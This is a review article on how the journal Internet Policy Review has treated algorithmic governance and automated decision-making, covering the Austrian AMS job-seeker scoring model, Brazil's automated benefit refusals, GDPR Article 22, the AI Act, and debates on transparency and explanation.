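# Algorithmic governance and automated decision-making in the journal Internet Policy Review

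## The journal and its concept of algorithmic governance

Internet Policy Review is an open-access academic journal on internet regulation, published by the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin. Authors pay no fees, according to EDCH's directory entry *Internet Policy Review*, and anyone may reuse the articles under a Creative Commons licence that requires only attribution. HIIG has publishing partners, and *Networked publics* (2018), a special issue announcement, listed four European research institutes as joint publishers in the journal's fifth anniversary year. The journal focuses mainly on Europe, and its *For authors* instructions ask for explicit reference to European policy.

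Internet Policy Review peer-reviews research articles, "concepts" (critical reflections on core ideas of the digital society) and the editorials that introduce special issues, but not essays, news reports or opinion pieces. Unreviewed work can make up much of what it publishes. After the journal's first year of operations, HIIG counted 32 academic papers and scholarly essays, 59 news pieces and 9 open editorials. A reader who sees the journal cited therefore has to check the format to know whether the piece was peer reviewed.

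Algorithmic governance is the ordering of social life through digital systems that sort, rank, predict or decide using rules or statistical models. Examples include credit scores, police forecasts of burglaries and the ranking of posts in a social media feed. Automated decision-making (ADM) is a narrower term for the use of software to make, or largely determine, a decision about a person. In 2019 the journal published two peer-reviewed papers on algorithmic governance. One defines the concept and maps the disputes around it. The other argues that scholars and policymakers worry about its risks without having measured them.

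### The concept paper

*Algorithmic governance* (Katzenbach and Ulbricht, 2019) was one of the first five entries in a new section of reference articles. Christian Katzenbach also edited the section with Bächle. In *Defining concepts of the digital society* (Katzenbach and Bächle, 2019), the two editors wrote that they wanted to find out which fashionable terms had analytic value and described something new.

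The idea of algorithmic governance is older than the term. According to Katzenbach and Bächle's summary, the paper builds on a long-standing theme that technology allows a specific way of governing society. This theme gained new appeal from more data, more computing power and better algorithms, and from the interest of governments and firms in solutions that seemed efficient and cheap. *Algorithmic regulation* (Ulbricht and Yeung, 2021) traces the separate history of the word "governance" to the public-sector reforms of the 1980s. States under leaders such as Thatcher and Reagan privatised services or contracted them out, and scholars began to write of "governance" instead of "government" because the state now directed services more than it provided them. By 2009 the sociologist A. Aneesh was using "algocracy" for rule by algorithm. Internet Policy Review published Francesca Musiani's "Governance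 by algorithms" in 2013, a paper that Katzenbach and Ulbricht cite.

They define algorithmic governance as a form of social ordering that relies on coordination between actors, follows rules, and includes "particularly complex computer-based epistemic procedures", or ways of producing knowledge by computer, such as predicting from past records. In *Algorithms, contexts, governance*, Gritsenko, Markham and colleagues (2022) quote this definition and call the concept arguably the broadest for thinking about the power of algorithms.

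The closest alternative term is "algorithmic regulation", which the legal scholar Karen Yeung defined in 2017 as "intentional attempts to manage risk or alter behavior" to achieve a goal set in advance. A regulator in this sense sets a standard, gathers information on whether people meet it, and intervenes when they do not. The Uber app fits this definition well, as a study that Ulbricht and Yeung discuss describes the company closely measuring drivers' behavior and threatening to exclude them from the platform. A news feed that unintentionally narrows what its readers see would count as governance but not as regulation.

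Ulbricht and Yeung, however, find "no clear-cut difference" between the terms and think that authors often choose between them based on their academic background. Their view carries some weight because Lena Ulbricht helped to write both papers. But the two definitions do differ on intention. The same article describes research on counter-terrorism databases whose operators pursue "security" without a clear prior goal, and on United Nations mapping tools that display the risks of haze and cyclones without recommending or deciding anything. Both order what people see and do, but Yeung's narrower, original definition fits the first awkwardly and leaves out the second.

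Katzenbach and Ulbricht's survey runs from the public sector through the management of workers to the ordering of online communication, and they find the same disputes in all of these fields:

- Datafication and surveillance. Datafication is the conversion of human life into digital information that firms and states can count and sell. Systems that govern by prediction need such records, so the demand for better predictions is also a demand for more observation.
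- Bias. A small skew in the data from which a system learns can grow into a large error in its output, and the error then falls on particular groups.
- Agency. It is often unclear whether the official, the software or its designer has made a decision, and how much room remains for the person on the receiving end to act differently.
- Transparency. People disagree about who should receive information on a system and what good it does them, a dispute that later pieces in the journal take much further.

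Katzenbach and Bächle add depoliticisation to the list. A choice about whom to police or help can seem like a technical matter once software carries it out. The case for a broad concept rests on such problems recurring across fields. The shared term lets a lawyer who studies police software and a sociologist who studies delivery riders compare answers to the same problem, when they might otherwise never read each other's work.

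Katzenbach and Ulbricht test the concept in two short case studies. In predictive policing, software forecasts where crimes are likely to happen or who may be involved in them. In automated content moderation, platforms use software to find posts that break their rules and to remove or demote them. Katzenbach and Ulbricht call algorithmic governance "multiple, contingent and contested". Its form depends on the setting and the legal system, and on who wants it, who has power and who resists. The two cases make a useful pair because similar prediction techniques raise different legal questions in each and provoke different opponents. Police use the coercive power of the state on residents who never agreed to it, and a mistaken forecast sends patrols to the wrong street. Platforms act under private terms of service, and the risk is that they remove or demote a lawful post by mistake.

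The conclusion rules out technological determinism, the view that a given technology has the same social effects wherever people install it. Two contrasting cases are enough for that, but too few to show which conditions produce which result. The same three adjectives could also describe nearly any form of rule. Tax collection, for example, takes many forms, depends on local law and meets resistance. Gritsenko and colleagues see this weakness across the field, where nobody disputes that context matters but studies often fail to account for how it matters.

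The definition also gives no threshold for "particularly complex". Some of the most disputed systems in public administration are statistically simple, such as the Austrian algorithm that estimates job-seekers' chances of finding work. A strict reading would exclude such systems, but hardly anyone excludes them. The concept is also too broad to be a good guide to law, because it covers both spam filters and refusals of benefits without measuring how much either matters to the person affected.

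Gritsenko and Wood (2020) make a more specific claim in a different paper also titled *Algorithmic governance*. They compared how speeding, disinformation and social sharing are controlled, and found that algorithms raised efficiency while reducing the discretion of those who govern. Another researcher could test that finding on a fourth case.

### Measuring algorithmic governance from the user's side

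Latzer and Festic (2019), in *A guideline for understanding and measuring algorithmic governance in everyday life*, argue that much policy advice may be premature or exaggerated because it rests on risks that scholars have derived from theory alone. One example is the filter bubble, the idea that personalised feeds seal people off from opposing views. Policymakers had taken up the idea widely, but Axel Bruns, in another of the journal's concept papers that year, found little evidence that filter bubbles exist.

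They study each application, such as a search engine or a music service, together with the people who use it. They do not study the code in isolation, because two technically identical algorithms can require very different policies if one recommends books and the other medical treatments. The applications all use algorithmic selection, the automated assignment of relevance to certain pieces of information. Governance here includes unintended effects, which they consider a major part of the subject.

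To find out how strongly such applications govern someone's life, Latzer and Festic propose five variables:

1. how much the person uses them, compared with other online and offline means to the same end, and whether they have changed the person's behaviour;
2. how important the person considers them;
3. whether the person knows that an algorithm is selecting, and roughly how;
4. which risks the person associates with them;
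5. what the person does to cope with those risks.

Heavy use combined with little awareness suggests strong governance, since people cannot guard against algorithmic selection they have not noticed. Someone who also reads a printed newspaper and knows how the feed works is less exposed.

The research then runs in three phases. The first uses interviews to learn how people understand the applications and to discover risks and habits missing from the literature. The interviews inform a representative online survey, which measures how common these views and habits are in the population. In the third phase, tracking software on the respondents' phones and computers records the sites they visit, their search terms and the length of their visits. The tracking matters because people misreport their own internet use and cannot report on algorithms they do not know about. The research covers four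 domains of life: social and political orientation, recreation, commercial transactions and socialising. These domains come from a statistical analysis of a representative survey of Swiss internet users.

The 2019 paper is a research plan and reports no results. Noemi Festic carried out interviews along these lines in *Same, same, but different!* (2020), which appeared in another journal, Regulation & Governance. Ulbricht and Yeung report that users did not follow algorithmic recommendations blindly and that awareness of selection was fairly high for information services. Only a few users were alert to the risks, but they had found various ways to cope. These findings give some support to the suspicion that theory had overstated users' passivity, though they are less reassuring about users who had noticed no risk.

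The objection to basing policy on theory alone is sound, but the proposed remedy covers only part of the field. It measures people as users, and many of the people whom algorithms govern most heavily do not use the systems involved. If police software flags someone's street or a welfare office scores their file, their browsing history will not show it, and they may have no opinion about it to give in an interview. Although the applications Latzer and Festic list include predictive policing and credit scoring, they base their four domains on what people do online. They also write that recent empirical work has tended to reduce the significance of risks such as manipulation, bias and discrimination. But the studies they review mostly concern echo chambers, the diversity of recommended content and attitudes to advertising, and cannot settle whether a hiring or lending system discriminates.

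### Who writes on the subject

The journal's list under the tag, Internet Policy Review's *News and Research articles on Algorithmic governance*, is short. It names twelve authors, including Natali Helberger of the University of Amsterdam, each only once. Authors recur only in the wider journal. HIIG lists several pieces there by Katzenbach, including one from 2020 on platform governance during the pandemic, and he had written with Musiani and Dmitry Epstein in 2016. Nick Couldry, Ulises Mejias, José van Dijck, David Nieborg and Thomas Poell, who contributed to the first concept papers, also appear in the contents of a 2019 special issue, which include *The recursivity of internet governance research*.

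So a fairly small group of scholars, some of them close to the institute that publishes the journal, has supplied much of the general vocabulary. Katzenbach and Bächle concede that their section offers mostly Western perspectives and an uneven mix of disciplines.

### The law in outline

European law addresses algorithmic governance by regulating individual decisions and types of use. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

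The word "solely" is difficult to apply. Latzer and Festic describe humans as in the loop and in full control, on the loop and able to intervene, or off the loop altogether. They warned in 2019 that officials and managers find it increasingly hard to go against a credit score or a ranking of job candidates, especially when others can see it. A system meant to assist people can become one where they step in only in exceptional cases, even though a human still formally makes the decision.

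The Court of Justice of the European Union decided such a case on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a score on a loan applicant, and the lender refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a number and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection, because the agency would not have to give the applicant an explanation under these rules and the lender usually could not. The ruling extends the article to some systems that only advise, and leaves national courts to judge how heavily a user relies on a score.

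The AI Act of 2024 sorts systems into tiers of risk by type of use. It bans a few practices, such as certain forms of social scoring. High-risk systems include safety components of regulated products and systems in listed areas such as employment, education, policing, credit and access to public benefits. Their providers must manage risks, control data quality, keep documentation and logs, and design for human oversight. A system in a listed area is not considered high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but this exception never applies to systems that profile people. Some systems below the high-risk tier have only a duty of disclosure. For example, chatbot users must be told that they are dealing with a machine. Most other software has no new obligations. General-purpose AI models, such as large language models, have separate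 duties. Ulbricht and Yeung called the tiers of the original proposal "fairly blunt".

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The first bans took effect on 2 February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models on 2 August 2025. The original text set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the duties on listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2027 for those on regulated products, but the omnibus amendments of 2026 changed this timetable. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed delaying the high-risk duties until harmonised standards and other support were ready, but no later than 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. The consolidated text of the regulation gives the dates that Parliament and Council adopted, which may differ.

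## Automated decisions in public administration

Public bodies often automate decisions because they have more cases than their staff can handle. Internet Policy Review has published peer-reviewed articles on two examples. Austria's employment service had rising numbers of job seekers and a stagnating budget, and Brazil's social security office had a long backlog of benefit claims. The Austrian model predicted job seekers' chances of finding work fairly well, and critics objected mainly to how the service planned to use the predictions. In Brazil, incomplete records and a confusing form led to refusals that a human official might have avoided.

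### Three types of bias

Lopez (2021), in *Bias does not equal bias*, separates three problems that usually go by the same name:

- Purely technical bias. The data differ systematically from what they should describe, but social inequality did not cause the difference. A thermometer next to a radiator, for example, makes the whole room seem too warm.
- Socio-technical bias. The data are wrong because of inequality. Software used widely in US health care estimated patients' medical needs from their past costs. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients, the software rated them as healthier than equally sick white patients.
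- Societal bias. The data are correct, and they describe an unequal society. If employers prefer men, accurate records will show women finding work less often.

Lopez counts an inequality only if the country's anti-discrimination law protects the characteristic involved. Austrian law protects gender, age and disability but not education. This rule avoids a choice between the many competing definitions of fairness, but it leaves out poverty, as Lopez acknowledges. It can also be unclear whether a record is faulty or accurately reflects society. The Austrian system recorded only two genders although Austrian law recognises more, and one could call this either an error or an accurate picture of how society treats gender.

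### How the AMS algorithm scored job seekers

Lopez's main case is a system that Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), announced in 2018. *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell*, by the system's developers Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter (2018), lists the inputs as gender, age group, citizenship, education, health impairment, care duties, occupation, earlier employment and unemployment, and the state of the regional labour market. The system counted care duties only for women. According to *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, by Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020), the head of the AMS defended this by saying that such duties had little effect on men's job prospects.

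The system used logistic regression, a standard statistical method that turns a weighted sum of characteristics into a probability. The developers estimated the weights from the records of earlier job seekers. The resulting probabilities sorted people into three groups:

- Group A had a chance above 66% of working at least 90 days in the next seven months. The AMS planned to give them less support because they would probably find work anyway.
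- Group C had a chance below 25% of working at least 180 days in the next two years. The AMS planned to refer them to outside agencies and spend less on their training.
- Group B was everyone else, and would get the most support.

Holl and colleagues published the weights of one short-term model as an illustration. It starts from a young Austrian man with only compulsory schooling, no care duties or health impairment, steady past employment in services and a home in a favourable region. His score is 0.10. One earlier, short spell of unemployment adds 0.65, perhaps because people who move in and out of seasonal jobs tend to find work again quickly. Being a woman subtracts 0.14. The formula 1 / (1 + e^−s) then converts the score s into a probability. For two people who differ only in gender, the calculation runs as follows:

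| | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| One earlier spell of unemployment | +0.65 | +0.65 |
| Gender | 0 | −0.14 |
| Score | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Chance of short-term work | 67.9% | 64.8% |
| Group | A | B |

The woman loses points for her gender and is therefore placed in the group with the most support, assuming her long-term chance is above 25%. A deduction helps people near the upper threshold and harms those near the lower one. Holl and colleagues did not publish the long-term weights that determine who falls into group C, but they published the overall results for people with complete records at the start of unemployment. Group A contained 39% of men's cases and 21% of women's, while group C contained 3% of men's and 5% of women's. Women were therefore more likely than men to receive the most support, but also somewhat more likely to be placed in the lowest group.

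Lopez is most concerned about people with several disadvantages. In the illustrative model, the young man has a short-term chance of 52%. A woman who is over 50, has care duties and is not an EU citizen, but otherwise matches him, has a chance of 28%. Someone with one disadvantage might be placed in group B and benefit from that, while someone with four could fall into group C.

The AMS used separate models for young people, migrants and others with incomplete employment histories. In Vienna, 29% of cases with fragmented histories fell into group C at the start of unemployment, and none fell into group A.

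The predictions were fairly accurate. Among people with complete records, about 80% of those in group A reached the short-term goal and 85% of those in group C did not reach the long-term one. The other 15% of group C, roughly 2,600 of the 440,000 cases, did find enough work. Allhutter and colleagues note that the developers published accuracy figures for only a few of the system's 96 models. Lopez adds that records from before the pandemic were a poor guide to the labour market of 2020, a technical bias that accuracy figures could not have revealed in advance.

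### Why an accurate prediction can preserve inequality

Suppose the model correctly predicts that a particular woman will struggle to find work, partly because employers discriminate. The AMS then treats her low chance as a fact about her and withholds expensive training, which makes finding work even harder. Allhutter and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which her failure to find a job enters the records and the next version of the model gives women like her a lower score. They also note that advisers could depart from the recommendation and that other policies could reduce the effect, although the AMS had recently dropped one that required equal funding for men and women.

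The AMS planned to focus spending on group B because it expected the same money to put more people into work there. In its experience, expensive programmes did little to improve the chances of people in groups A and C. If that is true, moving the money to group C could leave more people unemployed overall. But the AMS needed to know how much training would change a person's likelihood of finding work, and the model estimated only the likelihood itself. A person with a 20% chance might gain more from a course than a person with a 50% chance. Lopez would use the same predictions to find the people who most need help and concentrate on them, but that proposal also depends on whether the help works.

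Lopez also argues that the model would collapse without the protected characteristics, because it relies on them to distinguish between people. This seems too strong for gender, which changes the score by only 0.14 points, while being over 50 lowers it by 0.70 and a health impairment by 0.67. Removing gender alone would probably reduce accuracy only slightly, though the loss would be greater if age and health were removed as well.

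### The Austrian litigation

Austria's data protection authority banned the system in August 2020, before its planned national launch in January 2021. According to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the authority found no law specific enough to permit this kind of profiling. It also found that the system breached the GDPR's limits on automated decisions, because advisers with less time for each client might routinely adopt the computed score.

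The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December 2020. The Supreme Administrative Court overturned that judgment on 21 December 2023, two weeks after the EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA ruling, and the case went back to the lower court. On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the AMS. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that the court held that advisers had real authority over the result. They had to interview each job seeker first and could correct the score, and the software could not overwrite their corrections. People in group C would have kept access to 90–95% of support measures, though not to expensive specialised training.

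By the time the AMS won in court, it had already had to delete the system, in autumn 2020, and had lost work worth about €2.5 million, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. AMS head Johannes Kopf has ruled out reviving it. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) describes the judgment as supporting "continued use" of the tool, although the tool no longer exists. The court did not allow an ordinary appeal, so the authority was left with only an extraordinary one.

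The judgment gives other agencies a model of human oversight that one court has accepted, but it is weaker evidence that such oversight works. The court relied on the training, guidelines and monitoring that the AMS had set up, and advisers never had to use the system nationwide under the pressure of short appointments. The effect it would have had on job seekers' lives is unknown for the same reason.

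### Benefit claims in Brazil

Brazil's National Social Security Institute (INSS) automated decisions on a large scale. Its software compares a claim with the law and with a national register of jobs and contributions, then grants the claim, refuses it or passes it to an official. *Balancing efficiency and public interest* (Nicolás and Sampaio, 2024) reports that the software decided 2% of 378,000 applications in January 2021 and 45% of 405,000 in December 2022.

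The case for automating these decisions is strong. The INSS receives more than 700,000 applications a month, and a staff union said it had 19,500 workers but needed at least 30,000. A long wait harms people who depend on a benefit to live, even if their claim is eventually approved. When records were complete, the software could grant a death pension within 12 hours, and each simple claim it settled left officials more time for difficult ones. Nicolás and Sampaio accept that waiting times fell but give no figures for the length of the queue.

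The INSS automatically refused more than 800,000 claims in 2022, over 300% more than in 2021, while the total number of automated decisions slightly more than doubled. About 60% of the automated decisions in 2022 were refusals.

Nicolás and Sampaio analysed two government audits, from 2021 and 2023, and documents from the INSS. They sorted audit passages under five criteria for AI in the public interest, such as public justification and openness to outside checks. INSS managers did not answer their interview requests, and the institute rejected a freedom of information request on security grounds. So the study has good evidence on how the INSS ran the system but no sample of claims that officials and software both decided.

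It is hard to tell how many of the automatic refusals were mistakes. When software takes over more claims, it will refuse more people even if every refusal is correct, and an official might have refused many of the same claims. Claimants appealed against 50,464 automatic refusals in 2022, or about 6%, compared with an implied rate of about 7% for refusals by officials. The lower rate might mean that the software was no less accurate, or that people found its refusals harder to challenge. Nicolás and Sampaio report that refusal notices often lacked the details a claimant would need for an appeal.

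The evidence of error is much clearer for maternity pay. The online form asked whether the applicant had taken leave from work, and answering "no" triggered an automatic refusal. The auditors thought applicants could take the question to mean leaving their job for good, a misunderstanding that an official could have cleared up by asking what they meant. Refusals on this ground rose from 7,064 in 2021 to 60,379 in 2022, and the software issued 86% of them. Some of these women may have been ineligible, but a sudden eightfold rise is hard to explain unless the form misled applicants.

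The register was also unreliable. The 2021 audit found incomplete, invalid or inconsistent information in about 24.3 million personal entries. Yet only two civil servants worked exclusively in the INSS's automation units, and one person reviewed the 348 improvement requests that colleagues had submitted by the end of 2022.

Nicolás and Sampaio conclude that poor and elderly people suffered most of the harm. They infer this from national surveys of internet use, because the audits do not break refusals down by income or age. In 2022, 77% of people earning up to the minimum wage had used the internet, compared with 86% of all Brazilians. Only 19% of people over 60 had used a digital government service for employment or social security, compared with 33% overall. It is plausible that people who struggle with online forms get more wrong refusals, and that low-paid workers who have held many jobs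 have more gaps in their records, but checking this would require a breakdown of refusals by age and income.

Brazil's government lawyers are developing an AI system to help settle conflicts over refused benefits, according to *AI for the amicable resolution of administrative conflicts at the AGU*, by the country's Attorney General's Office.

### Which biases better data can remove

Article 10 of the AI Act addresses bias through rules on data governance. Providers of high-risk systems must use training, validation and testing data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination or harm fundamental rights, and take measures against them. Harmonised standards are meant to supply much of the detail.

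Better data can remove much technical bias, such as bias from outdated employment records. But Article 10 covers the data that developers use to build and test a system, and Brazil's problems arose mostly when the system was in use. Article 26 would separately require a European authority with a similar register to ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative, but neither article deals with badly worded questions on a form.

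Some systems may not be able to measure what they claim to measure. In *Programming the machine*, Hall and Clapton (2021) examine iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project that tested software for detecting lies from travellers' faces. They argue that such tools could discriminate against people of colour, LGBT people and asylum seekers, whose behaviour may not match a programmer's idea of an honest person. They base this argument on documents and theory, and do not measure error rates among travellers. Their argument still exposes a limit of Article 10, which applies to lie detectors at borders as high-risk systems, because a more diverse set of faces will not help if faces do not reliably reveal lies.

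Socio-technical bias is often easier to fix. In the American health care case, researchers changed what the software predicted, and the share of Black patients who received extra care rose significantly. However, collecting better data can itself cause harm. Lopez cites accusations that Google's contractors targeted homeless Black people for face scans to improve its face recognition on dark skin.

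Checking for bias may also require sensitive data, because a provider cannot easily compare error rates between ethnic groups without knowing who belongs to each. The original Article 10 let providers of high-risk systems process such data for this purpose under strict conditions. In the 2025 omnibus proposal, the Commission moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to other AI systems.

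Better data cannot remove societal bias. A complete and representative record of the Austrian labour market would still show that women over 50 find work less often, and might show it more precisely. An employment service could use that record to deny these women expensive training or to offer them more of it, and Article 10 does not regulate that choice.

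## Transparency, explanation and the power to contest

Critics of automated decisions often ask first for more openness. *Transparency in artificial intelligence* (Larsson & Heintz, 2020) cites a count across 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, in which transparency was the most common principle. The effect of openness depends on who receives the information and what they can do with it. An Austrian job seeker who learned her score could have asked an adviser to correct it, but she could not have determined from the score alone whether the system treated women worse in general. An auditor with everyone's scores could have investigated that, but might never have noticed a mistake in her record.

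### What transparency means

Larsson and Heintz distinguish algorithmic transparency from transparency in AI. An algorithm is, strictly speaking, a finite series of steps for solving a class of problems. Transparency in AI covers the whole system, including the training data and the setting in which people use it. Larsson and Heintz prefer the wider term because programmers rarely write discrimination into the code. It usually arises from the combination of a learning algorithm and its data, so a review of the code is unlikely to find it.

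Explainability is narrower, and in computer science it mostly refers to techniques for making a model's output understandable. These techniques may not produce what people ordinarily call an explanation. Someone who cannot get a loan wants to know the one or two main reasons why her neighbour got one and she did not.

Larsson and Heintz add six aspects that research on explainable models tends to miss:

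- Trade secrets. Firms have legal grounds for withholding code and data.
- Abuse. People who know how a system works may cheat it.
- Literacy. Users need a basic understanding of data and algorithms to benefit from information about them.
- Language. Someone has to translate the mathematics into words and metaphors, which shape what people understand.
- Data markets. Personal data pass between many firms, which obscures where they came from.
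- Personalised outcomes. Each person sees a different result, so authorities struggle to detect discrimination across a population.

Better explanations for individuals would help with literacy and language, but they would not reveal a pattern across thousands of personalised outcomes. Larsson and Heintz therefore ask for whom a system should be transparent. They also warn that the word "transparency" sounds good because people often speak of knowing as seeing. A firm can use that appeal to deflect regulation, and Larsson and Heintz cite a warning, from a study of US data brokers, about "an illusion of reform".

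Their preferred term is not clearly more precise, since they concede that AI has no agreed definition. They conclude that transparency means balancing interests, which leaves open whose interest should prevail when, for example, a claimant wants information that a supplier calls a trade secret.

### Who learns what under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 regulates online intermediaries and sets its strictest rules for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. In *Regulating high-reach AI*, Söderlund, Engström and colleagues (2024) examine the Act's rules on social media recommender systems, the software that selects and ranks what each user sees. They sort these rules by the direction in which information flows, following David Heald's 2006 scheme.

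| Direction | Who learns about whom | Main rules | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inward | Users about the platform | Platforms disclose the main parameters of recommendations and give reasons for restricting a post | Complain to the platform or use an out-of-court dispute body |
| Outward | The platform about its users | Platforms must offer a feed without profiling and may not target advertising using sensitive data | Predict and influence behaviour within these limits |
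| Upward | Authorities about the platform | Platforms assess their risks every year, undergo audits and give access to data | Investigate, order interim measures and impose fines |
| Downward | The public about the authorities | Authorities publish yearly reports and decisions on breaches | Hold the authorities to account |

Platforms know far more about their users than users know about them. Söderlund and colleagues give four reasons why disclosure to users cannot correct this imbalance: recommender systems are complex and legally protected, users cannot check whether a platform's account is true, even users who discover a bad practice have little power to stop it, and some harms appear only in aggregate.

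The last reason is the hardest to overcome. A clearer notice might help with complexity, but no notice to one user can show whether a feed steers teenagers in general towards harmful content. Similarly, auditors in Brazil found the problem with the maternity pay form by looking at thousands of refusals.

Söderlund and colleagues therefore give oversight authorities the pivotal role. Each year the largest platforms must identify systemic risks, such as those to elections or mental health, and act against them. Independent auditors then check the work. The platforms publish the results but may reserve confidential details for the European Commission and national authorities.

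This arrangement still starts from the platform's own assessment. Some auditing firms have complained that without detailed standards they would have to decide for themselves what complies with the Act. Approved researchers can also obtain data through the national authorities. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Data Access for Researchers under the Data Services Act* calls this a significant shift from earlier, unregulated access. However, a platform can contest a request by citing security or trade secrets. Söderlund and colleagues accept that much depends on how actively the authorities use their powers.

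The argument also applies to public administration, though there the state both runs and supervises the system. One public body can still act against another, as Austria's data protection authority did when it banned the employment service's algorithm.

### The Transparency Database as a test

When a platform removes or restricts a post, the Digital Services Act generally requires it to send the user a statement of reasons. The Commission collects these statements in a Transparency Database that anyone can study.

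In the peer-reviewed article *Trading nuance for scale?*, Papaevangelou and Votta (2025) analysed 439 million statements that eight large platforms submitted between 25 September 2023 and 25 January 2024. They looked at whether software or people had detected the content and made the decision, which countries the decision covered, and how long it took. They adjusted the figures for the number of users and compared them with the platforms' separate transparency reports.

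About 99% of the decisions applied across the whole EU or the slightly larger European Economic Area. Only TikTok, YouTube and X reported decisions that varied noticeably by country. Decisions tended to be faster when detection was automated. In France, where TikTok relied more on manual detection, its median delay was over 30 days, and some of YouTube's medians exceeded 100 days. Human review may not cause all of the delay, because platforms may give people the harder cases.

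TikTok submitted 235 million statements and X only 608,168, although each had about 125 million monthly users in the EU. Differences in content are unlikely to explain a ratio of more than 380 to one. Papaevangelou and Votta cite another study that found X had submitted 466,000 statements for a period in which it had reported over 2 million moderation actions. X also reported to the database that people made all its decisions, although its transparency reports mentioned automated tools.

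Outsiders could therefore catch a platform contradicting itself, but they could not check whether a particular decision was right, because the database does not link to the post. The Act does not require platforms to report the language of the content, and none of the eight did, so researchers could not test whether automated moderation works worse in smaller languages.

Papaevangelou and Votta still see the database as a step towards "observability", the continuous monitoring of platforms by outsiders, an idea Rieder and Hofmann set out in the journal in 2020. But they acknowledge that the database gives outsiders no way to change a moderation system. *Big data, small answers* (Groesch, Birrer and colleagues, 2025) judges the database against its three official purposes of transparency, scrutiny of moderation decisions and monitoring of illegal content, and concludes that it falls short.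 Papaevangelou and Votta's findings support that conclusion on scrutiny, at least for the database's first four months.

### The dispute over explanation

A statement of reasons raises the question of what counts as a good explanation. On 24 July 2025, the journal published two opinion pieces with opposing answers. Both came from the same Copenhagen workshop, and neither mentions the other.

Slosser and Olsen (2025), in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, respond to a 2023 article by Sarid and Ben-Zvi. Sarid and Ben-Zvi hold that administrative law asks for the reasons an agency actually considered. Officials can state their reasons and answer questions about them, whereas a "black box" system, whose workings nobody can follow, has no motives to report. Slosser and Olsen defend what they call the Universal Inscrutability Argument:

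1. Nobody knows in detail how a human brain or a large language model reaches a legal decision.
2. The law accepts human decisions anyway if the authority gives reasons that justify them legally.
3. Those reasons belong to the institution. An official who explains a refusal reconstructs the institution's grounds, and private motives do not matter.
4. A system without motives can also produce such reasons.
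5. If its reasons are as good as a human's, the law should not demand more of it.

They add that people often invent reasons for their decisions afterwards, which is one purpose of requiring reasons that others can review.

The last step is the weakest, because whether a decision is lawful sometimes depends on what actually caused it. If a system rejects a woman because of her sex and then produces a valid legal ground that would also have justified the rejection, the decision is still discriminatory. Slosser and Olsen could reply that a biased official can do the same, and they do want institutions to guard against persuasive but false explanations. But then the quality of the reasons cannot be the only test. An auditor can rerun software with one fact changed, which is much harder to do with an official, so it may be reasonable to hold software to a higher standard.

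Smith (2025), in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems*, thinks that a focus on explanations misses the main problems with ADM in government:

1. Governments treat concern about ADM as a lack of information and offer explanations of individual decisions.
2. Such an explanation lists the factors behind one decision. It usually omits where the data came from and how commercial interests shaped the system.
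3. Public bodies often develop these systems with private firms, which spreads responsibility across many organisations and lets trade secrecy hide part of the work.
4. A person may therefore receive an explanation and still find nobody to hold accountable, while harm to groups goes unnoticed.
5. Governments should also involve citizens and set up public monitoring and oversight.

Smith's example of a refused benefit claim is hypothetical, but the Brazilian case closely matches it. A woman refused maternity benefit would have learned from an accurate explanation which answer caused the refusal, but not that the question had probably misled thousands of others. Smith develops the remedies less than the criticism and does not say who should run the monitoring or what powers they would need.

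The two pieces agree that a technical account of the model is not enough, but their questions partly differ. Slosser and Olsen ask what justifies one decision, while Smith asks whether the public can control the system. They disagree about whether good institutional reasons are enough. Slosser and Olsen assume an institution that can vouch for its reasons. If a supplier's design choices determine the result and officials cannot examine them, the institution is defending a decision it does not fully understand. Its reasons might still meet Slosser and Olsen's standard, but Smith would see a risk of symbolic compliance.

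### The right of access and its limits

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that fall under Article 22. Warthon (2024) asks when a government may withhold this information. The article, *Restricting access to AI decision-making in the public interest*, appeared in the journal's special issue on AI systems for the public interest.

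Governments give two main reasons for secrecy. One is that people would game the system, for instance by changing their answers to avoid a fraud check. The Dutch government used this argument to withhold the risk model of SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud. A Dutch court found in 2020 that people had too little information to assess whether objective facts justified a suspicion of fraud. The other reason is that access requests take up officials' time. European data protection authorities do not accept cost to the public budget as a sufficient reason, although the GDPR lets organisations responsible for the data refuse clearly unfounded or excessive requests.

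Warthon would judge both reasons by proportionality, a test that courts use for restrictions on fundamental rights. The restriction must serve a legitimate aim and then pass three steps:

1. Suitability: secrecy must actually help to achieve the aim.
2. Necessity: no equally effective measure may restrict the right less. An authority might, for example, let a trusted intermediary examine the system.
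3. Balance: the benefit must outweigh the harm to the person's right.

Critics object that no common scale exists for weighing a right against efficient administration, so judges may follow their own preferences. Warthon accepts that this balancing involves value judgments but thinks the test makes governments give reasons that people can challenge. This defence is strongest for the suitability and necessity parts of the test, where an authority must produce evidence that disclosure would help people cheat and that partial disclosure would not work.

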